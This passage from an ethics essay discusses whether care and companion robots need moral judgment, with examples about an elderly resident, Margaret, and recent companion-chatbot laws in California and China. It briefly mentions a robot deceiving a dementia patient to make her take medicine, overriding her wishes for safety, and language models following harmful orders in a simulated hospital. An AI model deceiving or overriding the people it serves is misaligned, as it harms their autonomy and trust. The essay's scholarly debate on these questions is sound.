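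Sison and Redín think that a separate rescue robot could handle the river case, and that the other two cases arise only if people choose to leave the robot in charge. The second claim is a little too strong, because an old woman can fall at night when nobody is there to take charge. But they are right to be suspicious of the exceptions. A care home that cut its night staff from three to one could truthfully say that asking a nurse about every refused tablet had become inefficient. It would then be giving the robot the decision for budget reasons, without having asked whether the robot could make it well.

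### Trust and better judgment

In discussing whether people would trust robots more if the robots had ethics, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish trust from reliance. People feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but only disappointed when a kettle breaks. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to argue that robots need ethics because nobody can predict what they will do, and then ask the public to trust them.

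Formosa and Ryan think people can trust a machine in something like the way they trust a friend, by understanding the principles it acts on. But they admit that such a machine may be harder to predict and might deceive people for moral reasons, for example to get a patient with dementia to take her medicine. Margaret's daughter may well prefer a robot that doesn't decide when a lie is justified. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust doesn't count for or against moral machines in general, so it is at best a weak reason to build them.

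A bolder claim is that machines would reason about morality better than people. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, as few humans do. It would never be tired, biased or angry. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody could recognise such a robot without a standard of moral truth, which philosophers have not agreed on. They add that good moral judgment may require emotion, and that people who leave their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

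Returning to the self-driving car, Formosa and Ryan argue that a driver about to crash acts on instinct, while the car's software has time to take account of who is in the way, which is better whether or not moral truths are objective. They also think it would be "morally perverse" to refuse better decision-makers just so that people can go on making worse decisions. To avoid losing their moral skills, people could practise on each other, or through literature and video games.

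This defence depends heavily on speed, which a companion rarely needs. Impartiality is a doubtful advantage too, since Margaret may want somebody on her side. The skills people would lose are also hard to practise elsewhere. If the robot always deals with Margaret's refusals to take her medicine, her son won't learn how to talk to her about it, and a video game is unlikely to teach him.

Machine ethicists also hope to learn about morality by trying to build it into machines. Formosa and Ryan cite as an example the principle that MedEthEx learned from cases in which patients refused treatment. This is a reason to build such systems in a laboratory, but it doesn't justify giving Margaret one as a companion.

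Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that nobody needs moral machines, but for a deeper reason. For Aristotle, a voluntary action begins in the agent's own desires, and the agent knows what she is doing and why. A machine can choose only the means to an end that people have set. Its work is therefore production, which people judge by the product, as they do a carpenter's work by the chair. Action in Aristotle's narrower sense leaves no separate product and reflects on the character of whoever performs it.

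This is another argument that machines can't be moral agents, and it doesn't help a care home decide what to install. A robot that never acts voluntarily can still handle a refusal well or badly. Companionship also fits awkwardly into the distinction between production and action, because a conversation doesn't make a product. Aristotle counted a bed as an instrument of action, since people rest in it and produce nothing. Sison and Redín put computers among the instruments of production, but a companion seems closer to the bed, and the best way to judge it is by the life its owner leads with it.

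Sison and Redín approve of one part of Formosa and Ryan's reply, its attention to particular robots, purposes and settings. They compare this to practical wisdom, the virtue that Damiano and Dumouchel took as their model. In Sison and Redín's account, both the wisdom and the responsibility must belong to the people who design robots and put them to use. If a man sits in the back of a self-driving car on a busy road and it crashes, they hold him responsible because he chose the risk, even though he didn't want the crash. A manager who leaves a robot alone with twenty residents has made a similar choice.

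### Keeping robots out of some jobs

Sharkey advises keeping robots out of roles that demand moral competence, where the right decision is often unclear and depends on understanding the people involved. An autopilot can land a plane without this understanding, but Sharkey doubts that a robot could do without it as a teacher, child-minder, carer or companion, or even as a bartender, since bartenders have to judge who should not be served.

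Sharkey also objects to finding the limits of moral machines by testing them. Developers would rather show what their robots do well, and nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods to learn that it is bad for them. This challenges synthetic ethics, in which researchers learn by watching people live with robots. The coffee robot at Ølby was reasonable to try because the worst likely result was cold coffee. Experiments with a child's early attachments could do more harm, so researchers who want to study them should start with short, supervised sessions.

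The recommendation dates from 2017 and relies partly on what robots couldn't do then, such as make sense of a social situation. Language models have made this less of a limitation, though many still followed harmful orders in a simulated hospital. So the list of unsuitable jobs needs regular revision.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. It would now be ineffective, because companies can sell a talking robot as a companion without making any claim about its ethics, and its owner will still ask it for moral advice.

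### Medicine, discipline and company

Their discussion of complexity contains a more useful idea. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. Formosa and Ryan report that Robbins later called this kind of confinement "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it never has to avoid hitting anyone. They object that nobody can put barricades around a care robot or a companion, but whether that is true depends on the robot's job.

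Reminding Margaret to take her antibiotic can be quite a narrow task. The Andersons' robot, EthEl, weighed its duties and decided when to report a patient, but a simpler robot could announce the dose at six, repeat the reminder once, record what Margaret said and leave the rest to the nurse. People would make the moral decisions in advance. The doctor would decide how long a dose can wait, and Margaret would agree to who is told about a refusal. This robot would have no way of pressuring her, so Formosa and Ryan's worry about a robot that puts safety before her wishes wouldn't arise. The arrangement fails if no nurse reads the record, but in that case the home needs a nurse more than a robot that can make these decisions itself.

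Disciplining children can't be reduced to a narrowly defined task, because most of it is deciding what counts as misbehaviour. Suppose a boy in a classroom puts his head on his desk and won't do his sums. He may be defying the robot, or he may have been awake all night with a crying baby brother. A robot using a current language model could come up with both explanations and might even ask him which is right. But a child also learns from a punishment what adults think of him, and he should be able to dispute it with somebody who is accountable for it.

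A school can follow Sharkey's advice here without losing much. The robot can keep teaching fractions and call the teacher when a child stops working. Deciding when to call also takes some judgment, but a mistaken call only makes the teacher walk across the room unnecessarily.

Now suppose Margaret had stayed in her own house, where on most days she talks only to a robot that runs on a language model. One evening she asks it for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use a case like this to show how hard it is to define misuse of a robot. Formosa and Ryan think the robot should usually fetch the wine, as a relative would, because the risk is hers to take. The manufacturer could make that answer a fixed rule, so that the robot wouldn't have to make this decision itself.

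Margaret says that her son only rings when he wants money. The robot can agree with her, defend him, ask what he said last time or change the subject, and any of these may affect whether she answers his next call. A rule against discussing her family wouldn't avoid the moral problem, because she has little else to talk about and it would be cold to refuse every evening.

Designers could avoid the problem by giving her Paro, a robotic seal that can't take sides, but Paro also can't ask about her son or notice that she has stopped mentioning lunch.

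So a talking companion needs moral judgment to do this job, but it needs little power to act on that judgment. It needs tact to talk about Margaret's son, but it doesn't need to write to him, change her prescriptions or lock the front door. It probably does need to be able to call an ambulance. She could settle much of this in advance, as people do when they leave instructions for their doctors, by saying whom it may call after a fall and when it may ignore her protests. Her instructions won't settle every case, such as one where she falls and insists that she is fine but sounds slightly confused.

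Formosa and Ryan are cautious about robots that look after isolated old people, because families and institutions could use them to excuse neglect. They are more comfortable with companions for adults who are not vulnerable. An isolated person may have the most to gain from a companion, but she also has nobody to notice when it gives her bad advice. Sharkey would keep the robot out of this role. That is clearly right if someone would otherwise visit. If nobody would, removing the robot leaves the isolated person alone, and it would be better to require the supplier to have someone phone her every week to ask how she and the robot are getting on.

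### Seeing what the machine is doing

The joint cognitive systems that Dumouchel described to Huby and Ervas offer another way to divide the work, in which the person can see why the machine acts, what it will do next and how to stop it. People already use search engines this way, changing the search terms when the results are irrelevant. Scientists likewise treat a gene sequencer's output as information to examine rather than as the truth.

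Dumouchel's example of getting this wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Its software was supposed to push the nose down when the plane was climbing too steeply. In Dumouchel's account, Boeing made the system fully autonomous, so the pilots couldn't override it when it malfunctioned. Neither the pilots nor the system had the other's information.

This is slightly too simple. Pilots could cut the power to the motor that the software controlled, but Boeing had left the software out of their manuals, and the first crew to crash didn't know the software existed. These facts strengthen Dumouchel's point, because a switch is little help to someone who doesn't know what is happening or why.

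The medicine robot could easily meet all three conditions. Its screen might show Margaret that her dose is due at six, that it will remind her again at a quarter past and inform the nurse at seven, and that she can press a button to postpone it. A companion that runs on a language model meets them less well. If she asks why it defended her son, its explanation may not describe what produced its answer. She also cannot predict what it will say next, although the same is true of her friends.

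An owner could predict what her companion does if it had to announce every action that affects other people and wait for her to agree. For instance, it would read its message aloud before telling her daughter about a fall. It would also have to shut down without whimpering when she switched it off.

People also have to keep the companion informed. Dumouchel says that an artificial system can respond only to what its model of the world includes, so if the model leaves out earthquakes, the system will carry on through one as if nothing had happened. Only people outside the model can correct it. If Margaret's sister has died and nobody has told the companion, it may suggest that Margaret ring her.

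All this assumes that Margaret can supervise the machine. She can't during a stroke, and if she develops dementia she may not understand the message it reads to her. Joint cognitive systems therefore work least well for some of the people most likely to be given a companion, unless a second person shares the supervision.

Dumouchel also observes that a robot like Paro deals with a few people at a time, whereas ChatGPT answers millions and so concentrates power in the company that owns it. If Margaret's robot uses such a model to converse, she has no say over the model, even though she can switch off the robot.

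### What the law requires

Governments have begun to restrict companions by law. California's governor signed the state legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, into law on 13 October 2025. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions.

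According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), companies that offer such a system must tell users that it is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must always tell users they know are minors. They also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report on it every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the Legislature's digest.

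The protocol has people decide beforehand what should happen when a user talks about suicide, so the machine doesn't make that moral decision. Some judgment is still needed, because a user who says she has had enough may mean that she wants to die or only that she has finished eating, and something has to work out which.

SB 243 is about chatbots, but it may well reach some robots, because the California Legislature defined artificial intelligence to include systems that influence "physical or virtual environments". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law exempts stand-alone devices such as voice-activated assistants. A robot's manufacturer might try to use this exemption, but it would be a poor fit for a machine that keeps up a relationship with its owner. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims adds that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's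 purpose doesn't determine whether the law applies. A robot sold to remind people to take their tablets could therefore be covered if it also chats with them every evening. Paro has no language, so it falls outside the law even if its users become attached to it.

The duty to disclose that a companion is artificial would change little for robots, because nobody mistakes a machine with a plastic face and wheels for a human being. Turkle and the Sharkeys worry that people will think the machine cares about them, and disclosure doesn't address this.

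China's Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, limit how models may behave and make providers liable for violations (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). They apply to services offered to the public that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). This definition depends on what the service imitates, not on the device, so it would seem to include a talking robot but not a robotic seal. Providers also may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional reactions (Xinhua, 2026, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*).

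A separate set of Chinese rules from March 2026 may matter more for robots in care homes. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and conduct reviews. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs a review by experts. A team testing a companion on residents with dementia could fall under these rules, and would then have to justify the trial before it began.
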